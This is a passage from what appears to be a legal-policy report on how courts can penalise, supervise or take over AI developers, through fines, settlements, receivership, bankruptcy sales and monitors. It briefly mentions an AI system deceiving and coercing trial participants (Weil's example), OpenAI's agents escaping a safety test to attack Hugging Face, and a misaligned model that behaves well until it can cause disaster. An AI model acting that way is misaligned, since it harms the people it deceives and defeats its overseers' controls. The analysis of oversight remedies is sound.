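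The FTC has weaker powers. It had won $1.27 billion from a payday lender that misled borrowers about the cost of its loans, but in *AMG Capital Management, LLC, et al. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021) the US Supreme Court threw out the award because section 13(b) of the FTC Act mentions only injunctions. The FTC can still seek refunds for consumers, but it usually has to win an administrative order first and then go to court under another section. It can collect civil penalties more directly when a company breaks an earlier order or certain rules, such as those on children's privacy. A developer that deceives adult customers for the first time therefore has little reason to fear a quick and expensive federal judgment.

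State penalties can be far larger, depending on how the judge counts violations. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation from OpenAI. The maximum would be $10 billion if each of a million users in the state counted as one violation, but $100,000 if each of ten misleading advertising campaigns did. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 misleading communications.

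Penalties under newer laws written for AI developers are more predictable and much less threatening. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

### The profit of a company that loses money

OpenAI's operating loss in the second quarter of 2026 was nearly twice its revenue. If a court let OpenAI deduct all its costs, the company would have no profit to disgorge, however serious the violation.

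Under the *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment*, a summary of the law that the justices cited in *Sripetch*, a defendant can ordinarily deduct marginal costs, the extra costs of earning the unlawful revenue. Suppose a developer earns $200 million from a companion chatbot that it unlawfully marketed to children. It spent $80 million running the chatbot and $300 million training the underlying model, which it also uses in other products. If the court deducts only the running costs, the developer has made a profit of $120 million. If the court also deducts half the training cost, the developer has lost $30 million and owes nothing. The plaintiff has the better argument for excluding the training cost if the developer would have trained the model anyway.

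A developer that takes data without permission gains by saving the license fee, even in a year when it makes no profit. The *Sripetch* opinion cites a 1946 Virginia case, *Raven Red Ash Coal Co. v. Ball*, in which a coal company had to pay for hauling coal across a man's land without permission, although this cost him nothing. An author could similarly argue that a developer should pay for using a book even if the use cost the author nothing, and a court could estimate the fee from licenses that other developers have bought.

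A company's value can also rise while it loses money, because investors expect its users and data to produce profits later. In that case, a court will find a far larger gain if it uses the share price instead of the accounts. But the share price reflects the rest of the company's business as well as the wrongdoing, and it can fall by half before the company pays.

### What Anthropic paid for pirated books

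The best-known payment by an AI developer is Anthropic's settlement with authors and publishers in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi. According to AP (2026), Judge William Alsup found in 2025 that training chatbots on copyrighted books wasn't illegal but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired the pirated copies.

The final list covered 482,460 works. Anthropic would have owed $362 million at the usual minimum of $750 per work, and as much as $72 billion at the statutory maximum of $150,000. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work.

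Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the deal on July 20, 2026, after rights holders had claimed 91.3% of the works, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). She cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.6 million. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) relays an estimate that this leaves $3,127 for each claimed work, which authors usually split equally with their publishers if the publishing contract is still in force. Law firms filed two appeals over fees in August, and a class member filed a third, which could delay the payments substantially.

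Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from the two libraries, and any copies made from them, once its legal duty to preserve them ends. It keeps its models and the printed books that it bought and scanned. Authors gave up their claims over past downloading and training, but they can still sue over text that Claude produces or over anything Anthropic did from August 25, 2025 onward.

The settlement is probably a strong deterrent to piracy. If a printed copy costs $20, Anthropic paid about 150 times that per book. But the case had nothing to do with how Claude behaves, so the settlement gives developers no new reason to test their models or secure their weights.

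### Musk's claim to OpenAI's gains

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its early years. He later sued, accusing Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a moneymaking business. An economist working for Musk estimated that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had wrongfully gained between $79 billion and $134 billion, based on what OpenAI was worth, not on its profits. The higher figure is more than 3,500 times what Musk put in. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) puts the claim at $150 billion.

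Musk also wanted to remove Altman from the board and end OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Those changes could have affected safety more than a payment would have. A nonprofit board might have been freer to delay a risky model, but OpenAI would have struggled to keep the investors who cover its losses, including the cost of its safety work.

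A nine-person advisory jury deliberated for two hours before finding that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding on May 18, 2026 (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The American Bazaar gives cut-off dates between August 2021 and August 2022 for the three counts, and a claim was timely only if the harm occurred after its cut-off date. According to The Decoder (2026), the verdict form shows that the jury did not decide the allegations themselves. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

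The trial therefore left open whether a developer that abandons a charitable mission must give up what it gained by doing so. Time limits will be a recurring problem for such claims, because a company's mission tends to change gradually and the company's value may rise most after the deadline to sue has passed.

### A share of Clearview

Clearview AI sells face recognition to police forces, using billions of photos it collected from the internet. Illinois residents can claim $1,000 for each negligent violation of the state's biometric privacy law and $5,000 for each reckless one. Clearview had so many faces in its database that it could not have paid a full judgment.

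In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gave the class a 23% stake in Clearview's value. The stake was worth about $52 million at the company's January 2024 valuation of $225 million. Class members get paid if Clearview goes public or someone buys it. A court-appointed representative can instead demand 17% of Clearview's revenue from the date of approval through September 2027.

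This arrangement recovered more than Clearview could have paid in cash, and it didn't force the company to cut staff or security. But people who objected to Clearview's use of their faces now benefit financially when it sells more face recognition. Their stake would be worth $230 million if the company's valuation reached $1 billion. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed the deal, partly because it required no meaningful change in Clearview's conduct.

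A similar settlement with a frontier developer would create a conflict of interest. The class would gain if the developer released models quickly and raised its valuation, so the class's lawyers would have less reason to ask for restrictions. A court could reduce the conflict by fixing the value of the stake on the day of the settlement and letting the developer pay that amount later, with interest.

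### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out a basic limit of liability in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of a judgment above that amount doesn't make it more careful.

Suppose a developer has assets A and could cause harm L. It spends x on safety, which reduces the chance of harm, p(x). A developer that only wants to minimize its own costs chooses x to minimize

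x + p(x) × min(L, A).

Once L is larger than A, the size of the harm no longer affects its decision.

For example, let A be $10 billion and L be $100 billion. Suppose the chance of harm is 10% with no safety spending and halves with every $69 million spent, so p(x) = 0.1 × e^(−x/100), where x is safety spending in millions of dollars. The developer keeps spending until another dollar reduces its expected payment by only a dollar, which happens when p(x) equals $100 million divided by the most it could have to pay.

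| | Developer that could pay the full $100 billion | Developer that can lose only $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | $461 million | $230 million |
| Chance of harm | 0.1% | 1% |
| Expected harm | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Safety spending plus expected harm | $561 million | $1.23 billion |

The developer with limited assets spends half as much and accepts ten times the risk. This saves it about $230 million but raises expected harm by $900 million, most of which falls on other people.

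The model leaves out several things. T. Randolph Beard's *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990) points out that money a company spends on precautions is money it would have lost anyway if it went bankrupt, which makes safety cheaper for it. With a 1% chance of disaster, this effect is tiny. Executives also care about their reputations and about not hurting people. A disaster might also wipe out most of the developer's value even if nobody sued, because customers and staff would leave. In that case, the developer already has a reason to protect its $10 billion, and the threat of a judgment adds less incentive than it does in the model.

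The largest developers are worth far more than $10 billion, so they have more to lose than the company in this example. But an engineered pandemic could cost trillions of dollars, more than any of them could pay. A smaller company that fine-tunes an open-weight model might have almost nothing to lose.

One common answer is to require insurance, because an insurer that has to pay will charge careless developers more. Insurers don't seem eager to offer this cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was lower. Even $300 million is only 0.3% of the harm in the example.

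### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that when a model causes a small harm that could easily have been an enormous one, courts should add punitive damages for the larger risk. Developers would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. In one of his examples, a system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. The injured participants could sue for ordinary damages, but the case would also show that the developer had released a system that would deceive people to reach its goals.

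Suppose releasing a model creates a one in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion, and a 1% chance of a smaller accident that reveals the same flaw. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million, but no court could collect the full loss afterward. If the court instead adds $10 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer's expected payment is also $100 million, which matches the expected cost it imposed on everyone else.

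If the small accident caused $10 million in harm, the punitive damages would be 1,000 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional, which here would mean roughly $90 million at most. Juries also can't use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case. Weil's supporters can point to *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court considered the harm a defendant's conduct could have caused and upheld $10 million in punitive damages, about 526 times the actual damages of $19,000. But that was ten years before *State Farm*, and the potential loss was millions of dollars, not trillions. Courts also usually require malice or recklessness, a requirement Weil would drop, so the proposal probably needs legislation.

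Nobody can reliably estimate the chance of a catastrophe, either. If the jury in this example believed an expert who put the chance at one in a million instead of one in 100,000, the award would fall from $10 billion to $1 billion. A misaligned model might also behave well until it could cause a disaster, in which case no smaller accident would come first. Finally, a developer that could owe $10 billion for a near miss would have a strong incentive to hide it.

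A developer's assets also still limit how much damages can deter it. The $10 billion award would take everything the developer in Shavell's example owns, so a larger one would deter it no further. Weil's approach works best for wealthy companies whose models fail in small, visible ways first. The Hugging Face break-in is a plausible candidate for this approach, since it did limited damage but showed that OpenAI's agents could escape a safety test and attack another company.

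### What developers can afford

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), which draws on a securities filing. OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second. At those rates, they would need roughly this long to take in each of the following amounts:

| Amount | Anthropic | OpenAI |
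|---|---|---|
| $1 million (maximum penalty per violation under SB 53) | 8 minutes | 20 minutes |
| $1.5 billion (*Bartz* settlement) | 8 days | 20 days |
| $10 billion (Florida's maximum for a million violations) | 54 days | 136 days |
| $134 billion (Musk's claim) | 2 years | 5 years |

Both companies had operating losses in those quarters, so these payments were harder to make than their revenue suggests. Anthropic's loss was $567 million, so paying the *Bartz* settlement out of that quarter's cash would have meant raising money or cutting spending. Anthropic had also committed to spending about $895 billion, almost 600 times the settlement, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

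A company's growth can quickly make a judgment easier to bear. When Anthropic agreed to the $1.5 billion *Bartz* settlement in the third quarter of 2025, its quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, slightly less than the settlement. A year later, the same sum was eight days' revenue. Anthropic has until September 2027 to make the last of four payments, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*. Slow lawsuits against fast-growing companies therefore tend to produce payments that burden the companies less than the plaintiffs expected when they sued.

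### What a payment does to the safety budget

A penalty becomes a cost of business when it is smaller than the gain from breaking the law, and the company's size matters less than people often assume. A $1 million fine is enough to make a developer publish a safety framework, which costs less than that to write, but not enough to make it hold back a model for another month of testing. If the delay cost Anthropic 1% of a month's revenue, it would lose about $57 million. Facebook's share price rose in July 2019 on news that the FTC was about to fine it $5 billion over privacy, which suggests investors had feared something worse than a fine.

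A settlement payment can fund safer conduct if it is earmarked for that purpose. In 2022 T-Mobile agreed to pay $350 million over a data breach and to spend an extra $150 million on security over two years. Hackers took data from another 37 million accounts that November, so the spending didn't fix the problem quickly. A similar clause could require an AI developer to pay for outside testing or more secure storage of model weights. The court would need a baseline from before the lawsuit, or the developer could count work it had already planned.

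A payment for past harm could lead a company to spend less on preventing future harm. In principle it shouldn't, since the company owes the money whatever it spends on prevention, but companies that are short of cash do seem to cut safety. Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) that injury rates at US companies rose when they carried more debt or their cash flow fell. Nancy Rose's 1990 study of 35 US airlines linked lower profits to more accidents, especially at smaller airlines. An AI developer could cut safety research even more easily than an airline could cut maintenance, because fewer rules require the research and customers rarely notice when it's missing.

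Another concern, suggested by Shavell's model, is that a large judgment for an old mistake could make the next one more likely, even if the company has plenty of cash left for safety. If the developer in the earlier example loses half its assets to a judgment, it has only $5 billion left to lose. Its best level of safety spending then falls from $230 million to $161 million, and the chance of a disaster doubles to 2%.

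A developer that needs money can also release its next model sooner, because a better model brings in customers and investors. The payments made so far probably create little pressure to do this. Anthropic announced a $13 billion funding round in the same week that the size of the *Bartz* settlement became public, and its computing commitments give it a much stronger reason to hurry than any court has. A judgment the size of Musk's claim would create more pressure. To avoid encouraging a rushed release, a court could spread a large payment over several years in fixed installments, so that the amount owed would not depend on when the developer released a model.

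## Receivership, bankruptcy and forced sale

If a developer defies a court, the court can appoint a receiver to take over the business or hold its property. A developer that can't pay a judgment may file for bankruptcy and sell its models to raise money. Either way, someone new decides who can use the model weights and how much to spend on guarding them.

### When a court appoints a receiver

Federal law gives judges few written instructions about receivers. Rule 66, as reprinted in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, mostly requires them to follow "the historical practice in federal courts" or a local rule. Under that practice, receivership is a last resort. In *Gordon v. Washington* (1935), the Supreme Court said judges should use it only on a "plain showing" of a threat to the property. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (1989) quoted that passage when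 it denied a request for a receiver. The Supreme Court also said that receivership is not an end in itself, so a plaintiff needs some other claim for the receiver to protect.

Before appointing a receiver, judges usually ask whether the defendant has probably committed fraud, whether it may soon hide or waste its property, whether a milder remedy would work, and whether the appointment would do more good than harm. The U.S. District Court for the District of South Dakota weighed factors like these and appointed a receiver over two related companies after finding evidence of potential fraud and an imminent danger that more assets would disappear.

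The SEC, the FTC, creditors and shareholders are among the most frequent seekers of federal receivers, according to Stenger Law's *Receivership Sourcebook*. State courts also appoint receivers, but not readily. Law360's *Agtech Co. Beats Its Founder's Receiver Bid In Del. Court* reports that Delaware's Chancery Court recently recommended dismissing a founder's attempt to put the farm technology company HerdDogg into receivership because she had not supported her claim that it was insolvent. It would be even harder to show that a frontier developer with billions of dollars from investors is insolvent. A request based on the developer's repeated defiance of court orders is more plausible.

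Once appointed, a receiver typically takes over all management, and directors and officers lose their authority, as DailyDAC explains. A receiver in a recent FTC case against a tax-service firm can hire professionals, issue subpoenas and suspend the business if necessary, according to a press release carried by KCCR Radio. The receiver is an officer of the court, not an agent of whoever asked for the appointment, and owes a duty to everyone with an interest in the property. Bankruptcy works differently:

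| | Receiver | Bankruptcy trustee | Company reorganizing under Chapter 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | Someone the judge chooses | An outsider, usually chosen by a Justice Department office | The existing managers |
| Main duty | To the court and everyone with an interest in the property | To creditors, then owners | To creditors, then owners |
| Lawsuits over old debts | Stop if the judge orders it | Stop automatically | Stop automatically |
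| Usual outcome | Whatever the judge ordered, often a sale | Sale of everything | A repayment plan or a sale |

In a Chapter 11 case, a bankruptcy judge can replace the company's managers with a trustee because of fraud, dishonesty or gross mismanagement. Otherwise, the managers stay in charge.

### The ordinary use, and the nearest AI case

No court appears to have put a receiver in charge of a frontier developer. The FTC mostly uses receivers against small firms, to stop the owners from spending customers' money before trial. In September 2024 it announced a case against Ascend Ecom, which had promised that "AI-powered" tools would help customers earn thousands of dollars a month from online stores. The FTC said customers lost at least $25 million, and a federal court halted the business and appointed a receiver. Another court did the same with FBA Machine, which had made similar promises.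 Receivers in such cases mainly look for bank accounts because the businesses have hardly any AI to protect.

Character.AI's bankruptcy is a closer comparison. The company filed under Chapter 11 on October 12, 2026, and its managers stayed in charge. According to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), they asked to sell nearly everything "free and clear," meaning the buyer would not inherit the company's debts or most claims against it.

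In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer of Character.AI's platform and its users' data. The standard sale contract included none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The lead bidder, Smirks and Pangs, was formed the day before Character.AI picked it. Judge Brendan Shannon approved it as lead bidder on the condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it, and the backer turned out to be the New York investment firm Octave Advisors (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

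Character.AI's sale contract, signed in November, offered $10 million. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors, according to Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. Character.AI's promises about user consent and age checks would expire when the sale closed, and the buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules that would apply afterwards, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected on November 20.

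Smirks and Pangs raised its bid to more than $32 million at the auction, and the deal no longer includes the accounts and data of users under 18, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). About $24.7 million of that is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Excluding the children's data evidently did not deter the buyer, though the higher price was probably due more to competition from another bidder.

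The AI models are still for sale, although the states had asked Shannon to exclude those trained on sensitive data as well, citing the FTC's deletion orders against WW and Everalbum. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) supports the states, arguing that removing children's chats from the sale does not remove them from a model already trained on them.

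The states also worry that a new owner could reverse Character.AI's voluntary limits on minors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). Smirks and Pangs says in a press release that it will uphold the current safety standards, but nobody can enforce that promise like a court order. Judge Shannon, who was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8, could write the limits into the order approving it. The November contract let the buyer refuse duties it had not agreed to, but Character.AI has named a backup bidder, so the judge can insist on conditions with less fear that the sale will collapse.

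### A frontier developer in receivership

Suppose a judge orders a frontier developer to keep its agents off the open internet during tests. The managers pay the contempt fines and keep violating the order, so the judge replaces them with a receiver. Suppose also that the company's finances resemble OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026, when OpenAI had an average operating loss of about $135 million a day.

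The first danger is that someone copies the weights. A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection, so an executive angry about the receivership could send a copy abroad within hours. Judges often appoint FTC receivers without warning the defendant because defendants can move money just as fast, and the same secrecy would help protect the weights. But a receiver who locked everyone out would also lock out the staff who respond to alarms. It would be safer to cancel the removed managers' credentials, block bulk transfers and leave the monitoring team's access in place.

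The receiver then has to find every copy of the model weights. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana's *Local Rule 66-1* gives receivers 28 days to file an inventory of the property, which is far too slow for weights. A public inventory would also show thieves where to look, so the receiver should ask to file that part under seal. Under federal law, receivers lose control of the company's property in any district where they don't file papers within ten days. For copies held abroad, the receiver may need help from foreign courts.

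Cloud bills arrive within days. If the receiver can't pay, the cloud company may suspend the servers that run the monitoring along with those that run the chatbot. A bankruptcy filing would stop the cloud company from cutting off service over old debts without the court's permission, but in a receivership the judge has to order this protection. Bankruptcy also makes it easier to borrow, because new lenders can get priority over old ones. The quickest saving would be to stop training the next model, which would also reduce risk, so the creditors' interests and the public's mostly coincide at this stage.

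Staff are harder to keep. Their shares may be nearly worthless, and rivals will try to recruit them immediately. If 60 people run security, monitoring and incident response, paying each $1 million to stay for six months would cost $60 million, less than the company loses in half a day. Creditors may still object to paying people who bring in no revenue. A receiver who cut these jobs first would save little money and lose the people who know how the model fails.

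Lenders may have claims on the chips, the data centers or even the weights. In a memo, the law firm Quinn Emanuel names several data center deals that could end in legal disputes if AI chips lose value fast, as Stan (2026) reports in *Quinn Emanuel maps how AI data centre debt could unravel*. A lender whose collateral is losing value wants a quick sale. In bankruptcy, it can usually bid the debt it is owed in place of cash, so a bank could end up owning a frontier model with nobody to run it safely. The receiver should wipe the chips before handing them over and ask the judge to bar lenders from taking custody of the weights.

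Before selling anything, the receiver must work out what the developer owns. Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that a bankrupt company's AI assets may depend on other companies' data, software and infrastructure. Baker Donelson warns that licenses for these may not be transferable without consent. If the developer licensed part of its monitoring system from another company, a buyer could therefore get the model without that part.

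Selling the company whole keeps the model, the staff and the safeguards together, but selling it in pieces may bring in more money. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive license to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, and a seller can grant that kind of license more than once. If the receiver licensed a frontier model's weights to ten companies, creditors might recover more, but thieves would have ten more places to steal the weights from. Bidders could test the model through monitored access to the hosted version, so none of them would need the weights before the sale closed.

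Old files can also be sold. Spencer Fane describes archived staff messages and model evaluation records as potentially valuable training data. In August 2026, Google won an auction for bankrupt Spirit Airlines' data with a $10 million bid, according to Patterson Belknap's *AI Companies Find Value in Bankrupt Companies*. A frontier developer's messages would contain jailbreaks, unfixed vulnerabilities and training methods. The receiver should remove these before any sale, even if that lowers the price.

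A foreign buyer might need approval from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that can review foreign purchases, including those made out of bankruptcy, for security risks. In 2012 the Chinese company Wanxiang agreed to pay about $257 million for most of A123 Systems, a bankrupt American battery maker. A123 sold its defense business separately to an American firm, and CFIUS cleared Wanxiang's purchase.

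A receiver could split off a military contract in the same way, but the dangerous part of a frontier developer is usually the model that gives it most of its value. A full CFIUS review of a foreign bid can take 105 days. At $135 million a day, waiting that long would cost about $14 billion, so a receiver might choose an American bidder that can close quickly over a foreign one with better safeguards.

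Export controls are less predictable. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May it announced that it would not enforce the rule. The department can still act suddenly, as it did with its June 2026 letter to Anthropic. A similar letter could bar the developer's foreign employees from the model, possibly including some of the people who guard it. The receiver should talk to the department before the auction and require every bidder to name its owners and lenders at the start.

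### Limits on selling or abandoning something dangerous

A bankruptcy trustee can normally abandon property that costs more to keep than it is worth. Quanta Resources, a bankrupt waste-oil company, had a site in New York with more than 70,000 gallons of contaminated oil in deteriorating containers. The trustee couldn't sell the site, so he abandoned it, removed the 24-hour guards and shut down the fire-suppression system. The state had to clean it up.

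In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a bankruptcy trustee may not abandon property if doing so violates a law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from "identified hazards." The majority added in a footnote that this restriction is narrow and does not cover laws aimed at speculative future harm.

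A trustee short of money would be tempted to cut a model's security staff and monitoring systems, which are the equivalent of the guards and fire suppression in *Midlantic*. But *Midlantic* helps only if some law requires these protections. The best candidate is California's SB 53, which requires large developers to have safety frameworks that cover how they secure the weights of unreleased models against theft. The state could argue that leaving such weights on an unguarded server breaks this law. It would have a weaker case for released models, and a company whose revenue has collapsed might no longer count as a large developer.

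Filing for bankruptcy automatically halts most lawsuits against a company, but section 362(b)(4) of the Bankruptcy Code exempts governments that are enforcing health, safety and consumer protection laws. They can still obtain and enforce injunctions, though they can't use the exemption to collect money. If OpenAI went bankrupt, Florida could therefore continue to seek its order against the company, while a bereaved family's suit would normally stop.

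A court order can sometimes count as a debt. In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), a polluter ignored a cleanup order and the state had a receiver take over his property. The Supreme Court held that by then Ohio was in effect seeking money from him, so his bankruptcy could wipe out the obligation. An order telling a developer to keep its weights encrypted is less likely to count as a debt than one telling it to pay for a security program.

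*Midlantic* concerned abandonment, but the rules on sales are looser. Judges mainly ask whether the seller has a sound business reason and the buyer is acting in good faith. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must approve any new owner of a bankrupt nuclear plant, but no agency licenses the owners of AI models. A judge worried about a buyer would therefore have little to rely on except the buyer's compliance with ordinary law.

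Personal data gets more protection. Under section 363(b)(1), a company whose privacy policy forbids giving users' information to outsiders can sell that information only if the sale fits the policy, or if the court has heard from a privacy ombudsman and finds that no one has shown that the sale would break other laws. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office asked for an ombudsman in the Character.AI case, calling the privacy policy "ambiguous," according to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). Bot Mutiny reports that the ombudsman's review also covers AI-related assets. Courts could use the same process for the sale of a dangerous model, with a security expert advising the judge on each bidder, but this would probably become routine only if Congress required it.

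### How far earlier cases resemble a model

23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025 while holding the genetic data of about 15 million customers. The drug company Regeneron won the auction for the company with a bid of $256 million. A nonprofit set up by the former chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, offered $305 million after the auction had ended, and the judge still approved the sale to the nonprofit, as ION Analytics notes in *They're not over until the court says they're over*. The nonprofit promised to keep honoring the company's privacy policy and to let customers delete their data.

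Like model weights, genetic data is easy to copy and impossible to recall, and a leak could hurt relatives who never sent in a sample. After 23andMe filed for bankruptcy, about 1.9 million customers asked it to delete their data, which it could do one person at a time, but no one can reliably remove a single person's data from a trained model. A model can also start breaking into computers once someone runs it, while genetic data does nothing by itself.

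FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, had invested $500 million in Anthropic. Its bankruptcy managers sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, and the largest buyer was a company owned by an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi investors on national security grounds. The shares carried no voting rights and gave no access to Claude's weights, so the sale posed far less risk than selling a model would. Anthropic's valuation rose about tenfold in the next 18 months, but creditors were waiting to be paid, and the managers could not reasonably have risked the creditors' money by holding the shares. A trustee holding a frontier model would face the same pressure to sell early.

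Contaminated industrial sites are a closer legal match, since they too can cost more to keep safe than they earn. After General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, a trust took over 89 of its old properties with about $773 million to clean them up and find new uses for them. Money set aside this way could also pay to guard a model that nobody should buy. The physical comparison is weaker because polluted soil, unlike a model, stays where it is, and a fence keeps most people away from it.

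An AI developer can close without any court supervision, as the legal research startup Ross Intelligence did in January 2021. Thomson Reuters had sued it in 2020 for using Westlaw material to train a search tool, and Ross said the cost of the lawsuit had left it unable to raise money. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Ross in 2026, five years after it closed, but stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. A forgotten copy of Ross's search tool could do very little harm, but if a developer of hacking agents closed the same way, its model weights might sit in an unpaid cloud account without any judge knowing about them.

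### Whether a receiver would make the public safer

The main argument for receivership is that it removes the people who disobeyed the court and keeps the rest of the company running. Fines fall on shareholders, and wealthy managers may decide that a fine is worth paying. Shutting the company down takes the service away from its users and breaks up the team that maintains the safeguards. A receiver can carry out the judge's order from the first day while the engineers keep working.

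Courts have used receivers this way with public institutions. California agreed in 2002 to fix medical care in its prisons but failed, and a federal judge found that a prisoner was needlessly dying every six to seven days. In 2006 the judge put a receiver in charge of that care. Conditions improved, but the receivership was still in place nearly 20 years later. Few AI developers could keep their customers and staff under outside control for that long.

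A receiver's duty to preserve value for the company's creditors can conflict with safety. Suppose the developer's assets are worth $18 billion and it owes $20 billion. Releasing a nearly finished model would raise the value of the assets to $23 billion, but it would also carry a 1% chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion and leaves creditors with nothing. If the receiver holds the model back, creditors get $18 billion. If the receiver releases it, they can expect 99% of $20 billion, or $19.8 billion. They gain $1.8 billion on average, while other people bear nearly $10 billion in expected harm. This is the judgment-proof problem again, except that the receiver has a legal duty to those who gain.

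*Reading Co. v. Brown* (1968) gives creditors some reason to want a receiver to be careful. After a receiver's negligence led to a fire that spread to neighboring buildings, the Supreme Court held that the neighbors' claims came ahead of ordinary creditors' claims. But creditors still can't lose more than they were owed, and in the calculation above they already lose all of it.

A judge can largely resolve the conflict in the order that appoints the receiver. The order could forbid new releases without the court's approval, set aside money for security and monitoring before creditors get anything, and let the receiver reject a high bid from an unsafe buyer. Without such terms, a receiver who sold the weights to the highest bidder would be doing the job properly. The receiver would also need a technical deputy, because most receivers are lawyers or accountants. If the managers are merely slow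 or disorganized, appointing a monitor is a milder step that leaves them in place.

Creditors who dislike these terms can try to push the company into bankruptcy. A receiver must then normally hand the property to a trustee or back to the company, and either one's main duty would be to creditors. A government plaintiff can guard against this by obtaining the safety terms as a separate injunction against the company, which the government could keep enforcing during the bankruptcy under the exception for regulators. A private plaintiff could not rely on that exception, so a receivership won by a competitor or an injured user could turn into an ordinary bankruptcy sale.

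## Monitors, conditional orders and sealed custody of a model

A judge can leave a developer's managers in charge instead of appointing a receiver, but let an outsider check their work or hold a key they need.

### Four kinds of supervision

| Order | Who acts | What they may see | What triggers a stop | How a court punishes a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent monitor | An outsider, often a former prosecutor, who hires engineers | The documents, staff and systems named in the order | Usually a decision by the judge after the monitor reports a problem | Contempt, or a longer period of monitoring |
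| Special master | An expert the judge appoints | Evidence on the questions the judge refers to them | The judge's decision on the master's findings | Contempt, which the master can only recommend |
| Release after stated tests | A named laboratory | The model, through supervised access | A failed or missing test | Contempt for releasing without a pass |
| Sealed custody | A custodian and several keyholders | Nothing until the judge allows it | Nobody can run the model from the start | Contempt for keeping or using another copy |

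Under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can appoint a special master if the parties agree, or for work before or after trial that no available judge could do effectively and on time. A master could, for example, hold hearings on whether a developer's test environment was closed. If a party objects to the master's findings, the judge normally decides the point afresh. But a judge can't hand over the whole case. In 1998 a federal appeals court removed the law professor Lawrence Lessig as special master in a case against Microsoft because the trial judge had referred the case's central questions to him over the company's objection.

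An order that allows release after stated tests resembles the outside guardrails Florida wants for OpenAI, but it specifies the test, the pass mark and the laboratory. It should also limit retakes. If a dangerous model has an independent 20% chance of passing on each attempt, a developer allowed five attempts has a 67% chance of getting it through.

### The committee watching Google

In the search monopoly case against Google, Judge Mehta created a technical committee to help the government enforce his order to share data with rivals. The final judgment of December 5, 2025 sets up a six-year framework, according to the lawyer Aldo Badini. Committee members need expertise in fields such as software engineering and AI, and they must not have worked for Google or its rivals within a set period. PYMNTS reports that they can see Google's source code and algorithms under confidentiality rules.

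Mehta approved the first three members in January 2026, according to MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026). Those three chose the other two, a Yale professor and a technology executive, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*.

The committee hears complaints about Google and recommends which competitors should qualify for data and how often they should get it. Google can challenge any recommendation before Mehta. In a brief, Google (2025) had objected that the government's plan gave the committee and the plaintiffs too much power to define the company's duties.

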